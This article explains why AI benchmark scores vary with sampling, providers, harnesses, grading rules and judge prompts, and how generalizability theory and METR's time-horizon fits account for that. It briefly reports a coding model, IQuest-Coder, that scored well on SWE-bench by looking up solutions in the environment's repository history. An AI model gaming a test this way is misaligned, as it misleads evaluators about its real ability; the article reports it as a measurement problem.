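When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference is enough to change which one the model picks. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which "know" beat "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" beat "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. The two answers diverge from that word on. According to *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*, Thinking Machines sent the same request 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different responses, all identical for the first 102 tokens.

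Yuan and colleagues measured what this does to scores. They ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 hardware setups, which combined two types of graphics chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. The standard deviation of accuracy across setups was:

| Model | AIME'24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 | 1.6 |
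| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 0.9 |

AIME'24 is a math competition with 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. If a coin toss decided whether each answer was correct, the standard deviation would be 9.1 points. The worst case here is about the same, though that estimate is rough because it comes from 12 runs. Reasoning models are affected more because their long answers have many chances for a near-tie.

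Doing the arithmetic with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed nearly all of the variation. Another remedy is serving software that always adds numbers in the same order. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% from doing this. Evaluators who use a model through a commercial service usually can't turn on either remedy. Both make a score repeatable, which helps with finding bugs, but they don't make it more precise. Yuan and colleagues recommend that evaluators with enough budget run the model several times at a higher temperature and report error bars.

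Temperature can also interact with formatting. The paper for CyberMetric, one of the cybersecurity benchmarks, specifies a temperature of 1.0, but the released script uses a default that is effectively zero. The model Primus-Merged scored 17% at one setting and 57% at the other, and 274 of its 500 answers changed between right and wrong. Berriche and colleagues attribute most of the difference to whether the model followed the answer format, and they found this effect in only one of the 10 models.

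### Providers

Many companies host the same open-weight models and sell access to them. Epoch AI ran several of these models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, kept everything else the same, and averaged four runs. Every model's score varied by provider. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* estimates from Epoch AI's chart that GLM-4.6, a recent model, scored about 80% with the best of 15 providers and under 40% with the worst.

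Most of the causes Epoch AI identified were faults. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits. Others returned empty or truncated replies, or cut answers off below their advertised limit. Through one route, Amazon's service never received the reasoning-effort setting, so gpt-oss scored the same at all three levels.

Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. For the scores it publishes, however, it normally clears all errors first. The 40-point spread is therefore what an evaluator would get by not looking at the errors, and is probably a poor measure of the hosted models' quality. Established models such as Qwen3 varied less than GLM-4.6, which suggests that scores from the first days after a release are less reliable.

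This kind of failure also affects large commercial models. SecEval, another of the cybersecurity benchmarks, limits answers to five tokens, but Microsoft's Azure service rejects limits under 16 for GPT-5.4, so all 2,189 requests failed. The grader then searched the error messages for answer letters, and a few accidental matches gave the model a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

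The choice of interface to a single provider can also change a score. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer interface. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the industry-standard one on tau-bench, where an agent deals with simulated customers. Both figures come from the companies, which have a reason to prefer their own interfaces. Still, an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do should use the interface its developer recommends.

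### Harnesses

The harness is the clearest example of a large change in score that isn't caused by a bug. Epoch AI found that switching harnesses on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so the standard error of one score is about 2 points, and these differences are too large to be chance.

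The right harness depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Epoch AI considers a simple standard harness usually enough for comparing models. Evaluators who want to find out what the best systems can do need products such as Claude Code, which developers built around particular models. Tuning a harness separately for each model makes the comparison harder to interpret, because some of the gain may come from fitting the harness to the test.

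The test environment usually matters less, unless it is broken. The Decoder describes a coding model, IQuest-Coder, that beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench. The environment contained each software project's full history, including later changes, and the model had looked up the solutions there.

### Extracting and scoring answers

Multiple-choice graders differ in what they do when they can't find an option letter in a response. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, read the grading code of eight published benchmarks for models that handle images. Three graders choose the option whose text most resembles the response, two choose at random, one assumes "yes", and one marks the answer wrong. The last has a language model extract the answer, then looks for the closest option.

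The closest-option rule can give credit to a reply that doesn't answer the question. In MMAD, a benchmark of factory inspection images, a model was asked whether an industrial part was defective and replied, "The object is a nail." The grader rated this reply closer to "Yes", the correct answer, than to "No".

Hasan and Lwowski scored the same stored answers from five open models under different rules for unreadable answers. All five models were small enough for one consumer graphics card. On MMAD's 1,670 items, Pixtral-12B scored 44.4% when unreadable answers counted as wrong and 65.6% under the closest-option rule. Llama-3.2-11B went from 52.2% to 74.1%. The other three models always gave a clean letter, so the rule did not affect their scores. Changing only this rule did not reliably change the ranking on any benchmark.

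People then reviewed 110 of the unreadable answers without knowing the correct answers. The model had settled on an option in only 23% of them, yet the closest-option rule marked 72% correct. Counting them all as wrong was also inaccurate, because 17% stated the right answer in words.

Stronger models tend to follow format instructions, so this problem should shrink, but reasoning models introduce another. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking always gave a letter on MMAD, but it also repeated the options while reasoning. Of MMAD's 13 grading scripts, 11 take the last letter in the response and two take the first. The model scores 78.4% when the last letter is graded and 68.9% when the first is. The last letter matched the model's stated answer in every case that the researchers could check, so taking the first letter is a bug.

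A worked example shows how the written rule decides the score. Two invented models each answer 200 multiple-choice questions, with instructions to finish with "Answer:" and a letter. The evaluator stores the responses and grades them under three rules:

1. A response is correct if it ends with "Answer:" and the right letter. Anything else is wrong.
2. A response is correct if the model settles on the right option, by letter or in words. If it settles on none, it is wrong.
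3. If there is a letter, use it. Otherwise, use the option whose wording is closest to the response.

| Response | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right letter | 120 | 138 |
| Wrong letter | 30 | 58 |
| Right option, in words only | 26 | 1 |
| Wrong option, in words only | 8 | 1 |
| No decision, closest option happens to be right | 6 | 1 |
| No decision, closest option is wrong | 10 | 1 |
| **Score under rule 1** | **60%** | **69%** |
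| **Score under rule 2** | **73%** | **69.5%** |
| **Score under rule 3** | **76%** | **70%** |

(The example assumes that rule 3 finds the stated option whenever a model writes it out.) B leads by 9 points under rule 1, and A leads by 3.5 under rule 2, although that lead is only about one standard error. Rule 1 makes sense if a program will read only the last line. Rule 2 is better for measuring knowledge, but it needs a person or a judge model to read the responses. Rule 3 credits A with six answers it never gave, which is hard to justify for any purpose. Hasan and Lwowski recommend publishing scores under at least two rules, along with the share of responses that the grader could not read. Here that share is 25% for A and 2% for B, so readers would immediately see a reason for caution.

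Even when a model's answer is clear, evaluators can disagree about how much credit it deserves. CTI-Bench asks models to name the group behind a cyberattack. On its 50 questions, Qwen3.6 scored 32% under strict grading and 62% when related groups also counted. This 30-point difference is a better estimate of the scoring rule's effect than the gap of up to 70 points that Berriche and colleagues report for this kind of task, because their figure compares tasks from two benchmarks with different questions.

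An evaluator can rank the answer options by the probability the model gives each one, instead of having the model write an answer. On RedSage-Bench, this raised Gemma-4's score from 46% to 87% and lowered Qwen3.6's from 86% to 59%. The median difference across the eight affected models was 2.8 points.

### Judges

Judge models agree well with each other when they have an answer key. Hua and colleagues had two judges grade the same seven models on ARC-Challenge, and each model's average score differed by less than a point between judges. In the cybersecurity audit, a second judge agreed with 99.6% of the first one's verdicts. Safety tests rarely have an answer key, and the judge's instructions matter much more in those tests.

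For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected one response from each of six models to each of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response under 12 prompts. All the prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behavior. They differed in their wording, in whether they had the judge go through a response claim by claim, and in whether they cast the judge as an expert.

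| Model under test | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 |

If a developer required a harmful rate under 20%, DeepSeek V3 would pass with three of the prompts and fail with nine. Most of the variation came from wording alone. Two prompts with the same structure and the same expert role gave DeepSeek V3 harmful rates of 13.3% and 33.3%.

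The models' ranking varied less across prompts than their rates did. DeepSeek V3 ranked least safe under all 12 prompts, but models in the middle changed places. For example, Sonnet 4.6 looked safer than GLM-5 under nine prompts, less safe under two, and equally safe under one.

Copyright requests seem to be behind most of this. They make up a quarter of HarmBench, and the rate for them varied by 39.6 points. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and the rate for chemical and biological requests varied by 4.3. This breakdown is only approximate, because the category rates average about 9% while the rates for whole models average about 12%. A definition of harm based on actionable information is a poor fit for requests for song lyrics or book passages, which leaves the judge without a clear rule. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which prompt was most accurate.

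*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a larger safety study, found much less disagreement. It used two general-purpose judges to score 46 safety, security and privacy tests, and their scores agreed almost perfectly. But the study compared averages over groups of tests, where differences on single responses can cancel out, and it changed the judge model without changing its instructions.

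Average scores can hide a lot of disagreement. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) studied Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers to difficult prompts. Yorke kept 500 prompts and both models' answers fixed and had GPT-4.1 judge them under eight sets of instructions, at temperature zero. Yorke ran each set at least twice to measure how much the verdicts vary between identical runs. Earlier runs used two other judge models.

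| Change from the default judge | Change in average score (points) | Prompts with a different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None (rerun) | about 1 | 21% |
| Add that the task is coding assistance | 0.5 | 23% |
| Put accuracy first | 0.5 | 27% |
| Give a verdict without reasoning | 4.1 | 42% |
| Use Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2 | 38% |
| Use Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.0 | 35% |

Rerunning the judge changed 21% of outcomes (win, tie or loss), so that is the baseline for the other rows. Compared with it, the coding description had little effect. Gemini gave almost the same average as GPT-4.1, but the two disagreed on far more prompts than two runs of GPT-4.1 did. The judge that skipped its reasoning mostly turned wins and losses into ties. It changed only 6% of outcomes on a rerun, but that consistency doesn't make it more accurate.

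A shift of one point in the average usually doesn't matter when comparing two models, but it can change a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. Three identical runs of the default judge ranked GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models. An evaluator who uses single verdicts, for example to flag unsafe responses for review, can't rely on the average being stable. Only 26% of prompts kept the same outcome across all 17 runs with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

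## Estimating a standard error that includes pipeline choices

If changing the prompt or judge can move a score by several points, an evaluator can measure that variation and include it in the standard error. The evaluator runs a small pilot that varies the prompts, judges or harnesses to estimate how much each one moves the score, then uses those estimates to calculate the standard error of the planned evaluation.

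The method comes from educational testing, where an essay's mark depends partly on the topic and the grader. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on *generalizability theory*. In this theory, a score is one draw from all the scores that equally acceptable conditions would have produced. Each source of variation has a *variance component*, the variance it adds to a single measurement. The pilot is called a G-study, and the calculation that follows is called a D-study, or *design projection*. Messing adapted the theory to AI evaluation under the name *total evaluation error*, after "total survey error," survey researchers' framework for everything that can make a poll wrong.

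### How more items can worsen coverage

Suppose a model gets 80% of items right, and rewording the prompt moves its accuracy with a standard deviation of 2 points. The evaluator uses one prompt but wants to make a claim about any reasonable wording. With 500 items, the usual standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 points. The full standard error also includes the prompt's variance:

√(1.8² + 2²) ≈ 2.7 points.

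The table shows what happens with more items or more wordings.

| Design | Model calls | Usual standard error | Full standard error | Coverage of the usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 items, one wording | 500 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 81% |
| 5,000 items, one wording | 5,000 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 41% |
| 500 items, a quarter with each of four wordings | 500 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 91% |
| 500 items, all with each of four wordings | 2,000 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 90% |
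| 5,000 items, a quarter with each of four wordings | 5,000 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 67% |

(The fourth row assumes that 0.10 of the 0.16 variance in single answers comes from differences between items.)

Ten times as many items cut coverage by half, because the interval closes in on the accuracy that one wording gives.

Spreading the items over four wordings takes no extra calls. With 500 items, it lowers the full error to 2.0 points, slightly less than the error from 5,000 items with one wording. The printed interval is still too narrow, because the usual formula omits the variance from wording. With four wordings, that variance is 2²/4, or 1 squared point, and the evaluator has to add it by hand.

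### Running a crossed pilot

In a crossed pilot, the model attempts every item under every wording, and every judge grades every answer. Because all the wordings share the same items, a hard set of items lowers the scores for every wording and does not look like a prompt effect. New judges can grade stored answers, but a new prompt or harness requires new answers.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) is a tutorial on using language models to grade learners' English. To keep the wordings equivalent, it advises fixing the rubric first and then varying only irrelevant details, such as the order of the descriptions.

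Suppose a pilot tests one factor, prompt wording, by running 300 items once with each of four wordings, and the accuracies are 77%, 80%, 80% and 83%. Their variance is 6 squared percentage points. Some of that is chance, because the model's answers vary from run to run and some items happen to suit some wordings. If this chance variance is 0.06 per answer, it adds 0.06/300, or 2 squared percentage points, to the variance between wordings. Subtracting it leaves 4, so the standard deviation due to prompt wording is 2 percentage points. Stanford AIMS Lab derives the same correction for estimating how much models differ in ability. Without it, the models look more spread out than they are.

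With several factors, standard software fits a mixed model, which is a regression with a random term for each factor and each pair of factors. The model can also handle missing data. When Kishore deleted 3% of the ratings at random, the estimated variance components hardly changed.

Messing recommends a pilot of at least 30 items, three wordings and five trials per combination, which is 450 calls with one judge. That is probably enough to find the largest variance component, but not to measure the 2-point prompt effect above. With 30 items and one trial each, chance would contribute 20 squared points of variance, five times the 4 from the prompt effect, and extra trials would remove only part of that chance variance.

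He tested the idea on a study in which judges assessed political ideology in 150 responses. A pilot with 30 of the items and three of the five wordings cost $16, against $75 for the full study, and the same components were largest in both. The pilot's projection of the full study's variance was within 6% when judges compared two responses, but about 25% too low when they rated responses from 1 to 5. This was a lenient test, because the pilot was a subset of the full data.

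Components also transfer poorly between models. In Messing's simulations, projecting one model's error from another model's components gave variances that were off by 55% to 154%. The projection still identified the best design improvement about nine times in ten.

A faulty pilot can also make the pipeline look better than it is. In the study behind *Ask Which, Not How Good*, 99.8% of the repeated judge calls at first returned a stored copy of the earlier reply, because the service between the researcher and the judges saved responses. If unnoticed, this would have made the judges look almost perfectly consistent. Researchers can catch the problem by checking that each reply has its own response identifier.

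### Projecting the error of a planned design

With n items, v wordings, m judges and k trials per combination, a simplified version of Messing's formula is

Var(score) = σ²(item)/n + σ²(prompt)/v + σ²(judge)/m + σ²(item × prompt)/(nv) + σ²(item × judge)/(nm) + σ²(prompt × judge)/(vm) + σ²(rest)/(nvmk).

Each term shrinks only with more of the items, judges or harnesses it varies over. The judge term measures how much judges differ in overall leniency, so more items don't reduce it. The item × judge term measures how much judges disagree about particular items, and more items or more judges reduce it. Variation between harnesses adds another term, σ²(harness)/h for h harnesses. For benchmark accuracy, where the items are fixed, the first term drops out. The standard error is the square root of the total.

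If a pilot is too expensive, you can estimate a component from public results. Messing used Terminal-Bench runs under six harnesses to estimate that switching harness moves a model's score relative to other models with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Adding a harness effect of that size to the 500-item example, while still using one wording, would raise the full error from 2.7 to 4.4 points.

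The formula also shows which repetitions are worth running. Kishore illustrates this with simulated grades of 120 written requests. When one model graded every request five times with one prompt, the five sets of grades agreed closely (about 0.93 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). But a single grade had a *generalizability coefficient* of only 0.74. This coefficient is the share of variance that reflects real differences between the requests when other prompts and models count as equally acceptable. Five runs of the same setup raised it to 0.78, whereas four calls split over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variance components for the simulation, so these numbers illustrate the arithmetic and aren't estimates for any real grader.

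### What happened with real benchmarks

AILuminate, a safety benchmark, is Messing's main example. He took 141 responses from four models to 36 requests and had three judges grade them under five wordings, at three temperatures, eight times each. That made 50,760 verdicts, about 94% of them "safe". The variance of the average safe rate broke down as follows:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
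| Judges differing in overall leniency | 43.8% |
| Items differing within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the wording | 12.4% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

These shares would change under a different design. With ten times as many items and nothing else changed, the second and third rows would shrink to a tenth, but the standard error would fall by only 19%, and judge leniency would make up about two thirds of the remaining variance. The breakdown applies to the average of four models, not to any one of them. Because the formula has no term for requests, it treats four responses to one request as independent items, which probably understates the uncertainty about new requests.

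In his applications, Messing finds the usual standard errors too small by 57% for MMLU, 43% for safety and 41% for ideology ratings. For safety and ideology, he also computed the usual interval for each of 45 combinations of wording, judge and temperature. The interval contained the average over all 45 for 80% of the combinations on safety and 49% on ideology. All 45 used the same items, so these results don't include the variation between items that the usual interval allows for. Coverage would have been even lower with new items each time.

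On Chatbot Arena data, the usual interval's coverage fell to 78% with 2,000 comparisons, while the full interval's coverage stayed at or above 95%. Averaging over three judges and five wordings also made the verdicts more accurate. Agreement with the human voters rose from 67.0% to 72.5% when judges rated each answer from 1 to 5, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they picked the better answer directly.

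For MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, Messing compared ways of allocating a fixed number of calls across a pool of 200 questions. Asking each question three times with one wording was wasteful. According to the design projection, it was better to add questions first, then add wordings once all 200 were in use. This halved the error when many calls were available. The resulting intervals covered the true accuracy at least 98% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the usual intervals. However, the full exam has about 14,000 questions, so an evaluator could have used more of them instead. The result is more relevant to small benchmarks that are hard to extend.

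MLCommons, the non-profit that makes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for this work. AILuminate already uses several judge models together, so the finding that panels beat single judges favors MLCommons's existing approach. Messing also discloses financial interests in AI-related companies and has accepted a job at Google DeepMind.

Independent evidence supports his point about judges. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench and grade one another from 1 to 10. With one answer per question and one judge, differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in each model's score. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. Qwen 2.5, the smallest of the five, ranked itself joint first, although the panel as a whole ranked it last.

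### Where the estimates are weakest

A variance estimated from only three judges or four prompt wordings is imprecise. In the invented pilot, the estimated prompt standard deviation is 2 points, but its 95% interval runs from 0 to about 9. Ten wordings with the same spread would narrow the interval to between 0.9 and 4.2. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings for this reason. Competent judges are harder to add. In the tutorial's simulation with three judges, the upper limit for the judge variance was more than 50 times the estimate.

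Plugging such estimates into the formula as if they were exact makes the interval too narrow. Messing reports coverage of 80% to 90% when a factor has about three levels. His remedy is a parametric bootstrap, which simulates many pilots from the fitted model, re-estimates everything for each one, and measures how much the results vary. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses a Bayesian version that carries the uncertainty about the components through to the final reliability figure.

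The estimate also depends on which prompts the evaluator counts as interchangeable. Messing had a language model paraphrase one seed instruction, and he warns that such paraphrases may resemble each other more than prompts written by different researchers would, which would make the prompt component too small. *Knowledge without Wisdom* instead treats a plain prompt, a step-by-step reasoning prompt and one that imitates document retrieval as samples of common practice. Messing's rules would not allow that mix, because the prompts differ in how much reasoning they ask for. On AILuminate, wording by itself contributed under 0.5% of the variance, but in Zhang's experiment on HarmBench, changing the judge's instructions moved one model's harmful rate by 24 points, so an evaluator can't assume that a prompt component estimated on one safety test will fit another.

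The formula assumes that effects add up in percentage points, which Messing considers adequate for rates between 30% and 70%. AILuminate's safe rate is outside that range, at 94%. When Messing refitted the model on the log-odds scale, judges' disagreement about particular items remained the largest random component, but its share of the variation in single verdicts rose from 44% to 87%.

He also tested whether better judges would agree more. Using 24 AILuminate items, he found that disagreement about particular items made up 61% of the variance among frontier judges and 24% among the original, mixed group. He concludes that frontier judges disagree more, but these percentages are shares of different totals, so a larger share doesn't necessarily mean more disagreement. With so few items, a few borderline responses could also account for the result.

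Judges sometimes differ so much that their average is meaningless. In the ideology study, three judges compared pairs of responses. One judge gave 5% to 15% of its wins to the response shown first, another gave 22% to 34%, and the third gave 55% to 71%. Messing left this case out of his coverage table because no interval can make an average of three incompatible answers meaningful. The evaluator has to find out what is wrong with the scoring.

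Variance components don't reveal a bias that all the judges share. Kishore built one into the simulation by making every model favor longer responses. The averaged grades had a generalizability coefficient of 0.93 and agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. The bias appeared only in a check of whether the gap between model and human grades grew with response length.

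### A fixed panel or judges in general

Messing's model treats judges as fixed, but his intervals include variance for new judges. Zhu and colleagues give a formula that makes the difference explicit. If the target is the average over a panel of M judges, and the evaluator draws m of them at random, the judge term is

σ²(judge)/m × (M − m)/(M − 1).

This term equals the whole judge variance when one judge grades and zero when all M judges on the panel grade, because no other panel member could have replaced them. Messing's AILuminate formula keeps σ²(judge)/m even when the whole panel grades, which makes the interval too wide for a claim about that panel. A claim about judges in general does need the term, but Messing's estimate of it is too small on average because he divides the squared differences between judges by m instead of m − 1. With three judges, the estimate is on average a third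 too low.

Whether the formula includes the term affects what to spend money on. When an earlier version left it out, doubling the number of items looked like the best way to improve the AILuminate estimate. With the term included, adding judges is best.

An evaluator can get most of the benefit of a panel at the price of one judge. Zhu and colleagues shuffle the items and rotate through the judges, so that each answer gets one verdict but every judge grades an equal share. Their estimates for GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench, with one answer per question, imply these standard errors on the 10-point scale:

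| Judges | The claim is about | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One for all 80 questions | That judge's grades | 0.13 |
| One for all 80 questions | The panel of five | 0.60 |
| Five in rotation | The panel of five | 0.13 |
| Five in rotation | Similar judges in general | 0.32 |

In the third case, the usual formula gives about 0.14, which is slightly too large, so the evaluator can safely report the usual error bar. In the last case, the formula's result is still less than half the correct value.

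Rotation also gives steadier rankings. With five answers per question and one verdict per answer, the top-ranked model differed from the panel's choice 51% of the time with a single judge and 20% of the time with rotating judges. Rotation cancels only each judge's average leniency toward a model, and it costs the same as using a single judge only if the judges are similarly priced.

### When the claim is a comparison

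When two models face the same prompts and judges, leniency cancels out of the comparison, and the remaining pipeline error comes from judges or prompts that favor one model. Messing acknowledges that his decomposition doesn't capture this error when it comes from judges, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* makes that omission its main criticism. It argues that Messing's framework treats the item as the thing being measured, which suits labeling data, whereas a benchmark is supposed to measure the system. The criticism doesn't affect the standard error of a single score, but it means that an evaluator who wants to rank models needs to include several models in the pilot.

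The paper does this with 42 systems and 350,000 judgments. On MT-Bench questions, with a generic scoring rubric and one judge, the generalizability coefficient for systems could not exceed 0.60, however many items were used. The usual minimum is 0.80, and reaching it with 30 items would have taken 25 judges. These figures came from a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. With only the six current models as judges, the one-judge limit rose to just under 0.80 and the number of judges needed fell to five. A reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the report names the judges.

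Changing what the judge is asked can help more than adding judges. In a matched comparison, using MT-Bench's own instructions, which have a 10-point scale and supply reference answers for some questions, reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. Asking which of two answers was better raised the limit to 0.99, so one judge was enough. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

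In Messing's ideology study, by contrast, switching from ratings to paired comparisons raised the judge-related share of variance from 14.5% to 49.7%. His judges still picked the second response 66% of the time after he balanced the order, which may partly explain why the results conflict. A pilot should use the same format as the full evaluation.

### What it costs

Running every prompt with every judge multiplies the number of calls, so a team with a fixed budget may reasonably ask whether the smaller standard error justifies them. Messing compared 360 designs for AILuminate. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each takes 9 times as many calls and cuts the standard error by 49%. The full design, with five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions, takes 120 times as many calls as the one-prompt, one-judge design but cuts the error by only another 5%. A team that can't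 spend more could still lower its standard error by 9% by using fewer items and more judges.

Making nine times as many calls costs little here because only the grading is repeated and each verdict is a few characters long. At the price per call in the ideology study, grading 141 responses nine times would cost less than $2.

In agent tests, every new prompt or harness requires another full attempt at the task. But a team that already plans five trials per task can word the prompt differently in each trial at no extra cost. It can also vary the harness if it has more than one that works. If it has only one, the standard error applies only to that harness, and the team should name it in the claim.

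## When the headline number comes from a fitted model

Most of the scores discussed so far are averages of graded answers. Other headline numbers come from a curve fitted to the grades, so the evaluator must also choose the curve's shape, the weight of each item and any penalty used in the fitting. The best-documented example is the *time horizon* published by METR, a research nonprofit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines it as the time people typically take on tasks that an AI model completes with 50% probability. An AI model with a 12-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, though it usually works much faster.

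Many people rely on this number. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople posting METR's time-horizon chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

### From graded attempts to a horizon

In early 2026, METR used a suite called Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and the longest take less than 30 hours. For most tasks, METR paid professionals to attempt the task, timed them, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI model typically attempts each task six to eight times, and each attempt passes or fails.

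METR then fits a logistic curve for each AI model. If a task takes people a time t, the model's chance of success is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

The fit estimates two numbers. The 50% horizon is h, since p is one half when t = h. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

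With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 1.2 hours. If β were 1, it would be 3 hours.

The fitting picks the h and β that maximize the weighted log-likelihood,

Σ w × [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)],

where the sum runs over tasks, S is the share of attempts that passed and w is the task's weight. METR groups the tasks into about 80 families of similar tasks and sets w to 1 divided by the square root of the family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family of one. With equal weights for tasks it would count 16 times as much, and with equal weights for families it would count the same. Each scheme averages over a different population of tasks, so the choice is partly about the target quantity. It makes little difference here: dropping the weights changed the horizons by less than 10%.

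METR calculates the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts within each task. For each bootstrap sample, METR recalculates the weights and refits the curve.

Resampling whole tasks matters because attempts at the same task are far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all passes or all failures if attempts were independent, but the actual share was 83%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest.

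### Why failures on one-minute tasks lengthen the horizon

Suppose two AI models, A and B, each make 100 attempts at tasks of four lengths. They do equally well except on the easiest tasks, where B makes five careless mistakes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on 1-minute tasks | 100 | 95 |
| Passes on 8-minute tasks | 98 | 98 |
| Passes on 64-minute tasks | 85 | 85 |
| Passes on 512-minute tasks | 55 | 55 |
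| Fitted slope β | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| **50% horizon** | **10.2 hours** | **14.5 hours** |
| **80% horizon** | **2.0 hours** | **1.4 hours** |

Model B is never better than model A and sometimes worse, yet its 50% horizon is over four hours longer.

The curve that fits model A predicts 99.6% success on one-minute tasks, or less than one failure in 100. Five failures would be very improbable under that curve, and the log-likelihood heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. A flatter curve, which predicts 98.3% success, makes the failures less improbable. But the curve has only one slope, so flattening it for short tasks also makes it fall more slowly beyond the longest tasks and cross 50% later. Results on longer tasks would limit this effect, but the example has none, just as METR's suite had no tasks over 30 hours.

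METR found the same effect in real data from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When it replaced every result on tasks under 15 minutes with a success and refitted the curve, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. Opus 4.6 was the only AI model whose 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because it was closest to the limit of the task suite.

A modeling mistake had also flattened the curves. Until March 3, 2026, METR's code subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from the log-likelihood. Such penalties, called *regularization*, can stabilize a fit when data are scarce, but this one had no good justification and pulled every slope toward zero. The flatter curves lengthened the 50% horizons of strong AI models, shortened those of weak ones, and generally lowered the 80% horizons. The correction reduced recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, so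 the mistake had inflated them by up to 25%. The bootstrap could not have revealed the mistake, because every refit used the same penalty.

### Refitting Claude Opus 4.6

After the correction, Alexander Barry of METR checked how much other defensible choices would change the horizons. He focused on Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. The values marked "about" in the table are calculated from the percentage changes he reports.

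| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's curve, all tasks | 11h 59m | about 1h 10m |
| One slope shared by all AI models | about 8h 20m | about 1h 35m |
| Private tasks only | 7h 11m | about 50m |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | 7h 38m | 1h 16m |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5h 20m | 1h 1m |

Barry tried about a dozen curves. One capped the success rate at 99.5% to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Others had thicker tails, were fitted by minimizing squared error instead of maximizing likelihood, or used a moving average instead of a formula. For recent AI models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Both shifts would be expected if failures on easy tasks had made the original curve too flat.

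To compare the curves, Barry left out one task family at a time and predicted its results from the rest. The curve with a single slope shared by all AI models predicted best on both of his error measures, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that the shared-slope curve beat METR's standard curve on 11 of 12 measures. It gives a horizon about 30% below the headline figure, and because it predicts best, there is a good case for publishing its horizon instead.

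The result for private tasks has a different cause. About 15% of the tasks are public, so AI developers could have trained on them. Leaving them out changed most 50% horizons by only 5–10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five public AI research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.6 passed 86–100% of its attempts, compared with 0–50% for the previous model, Opus 4.5.

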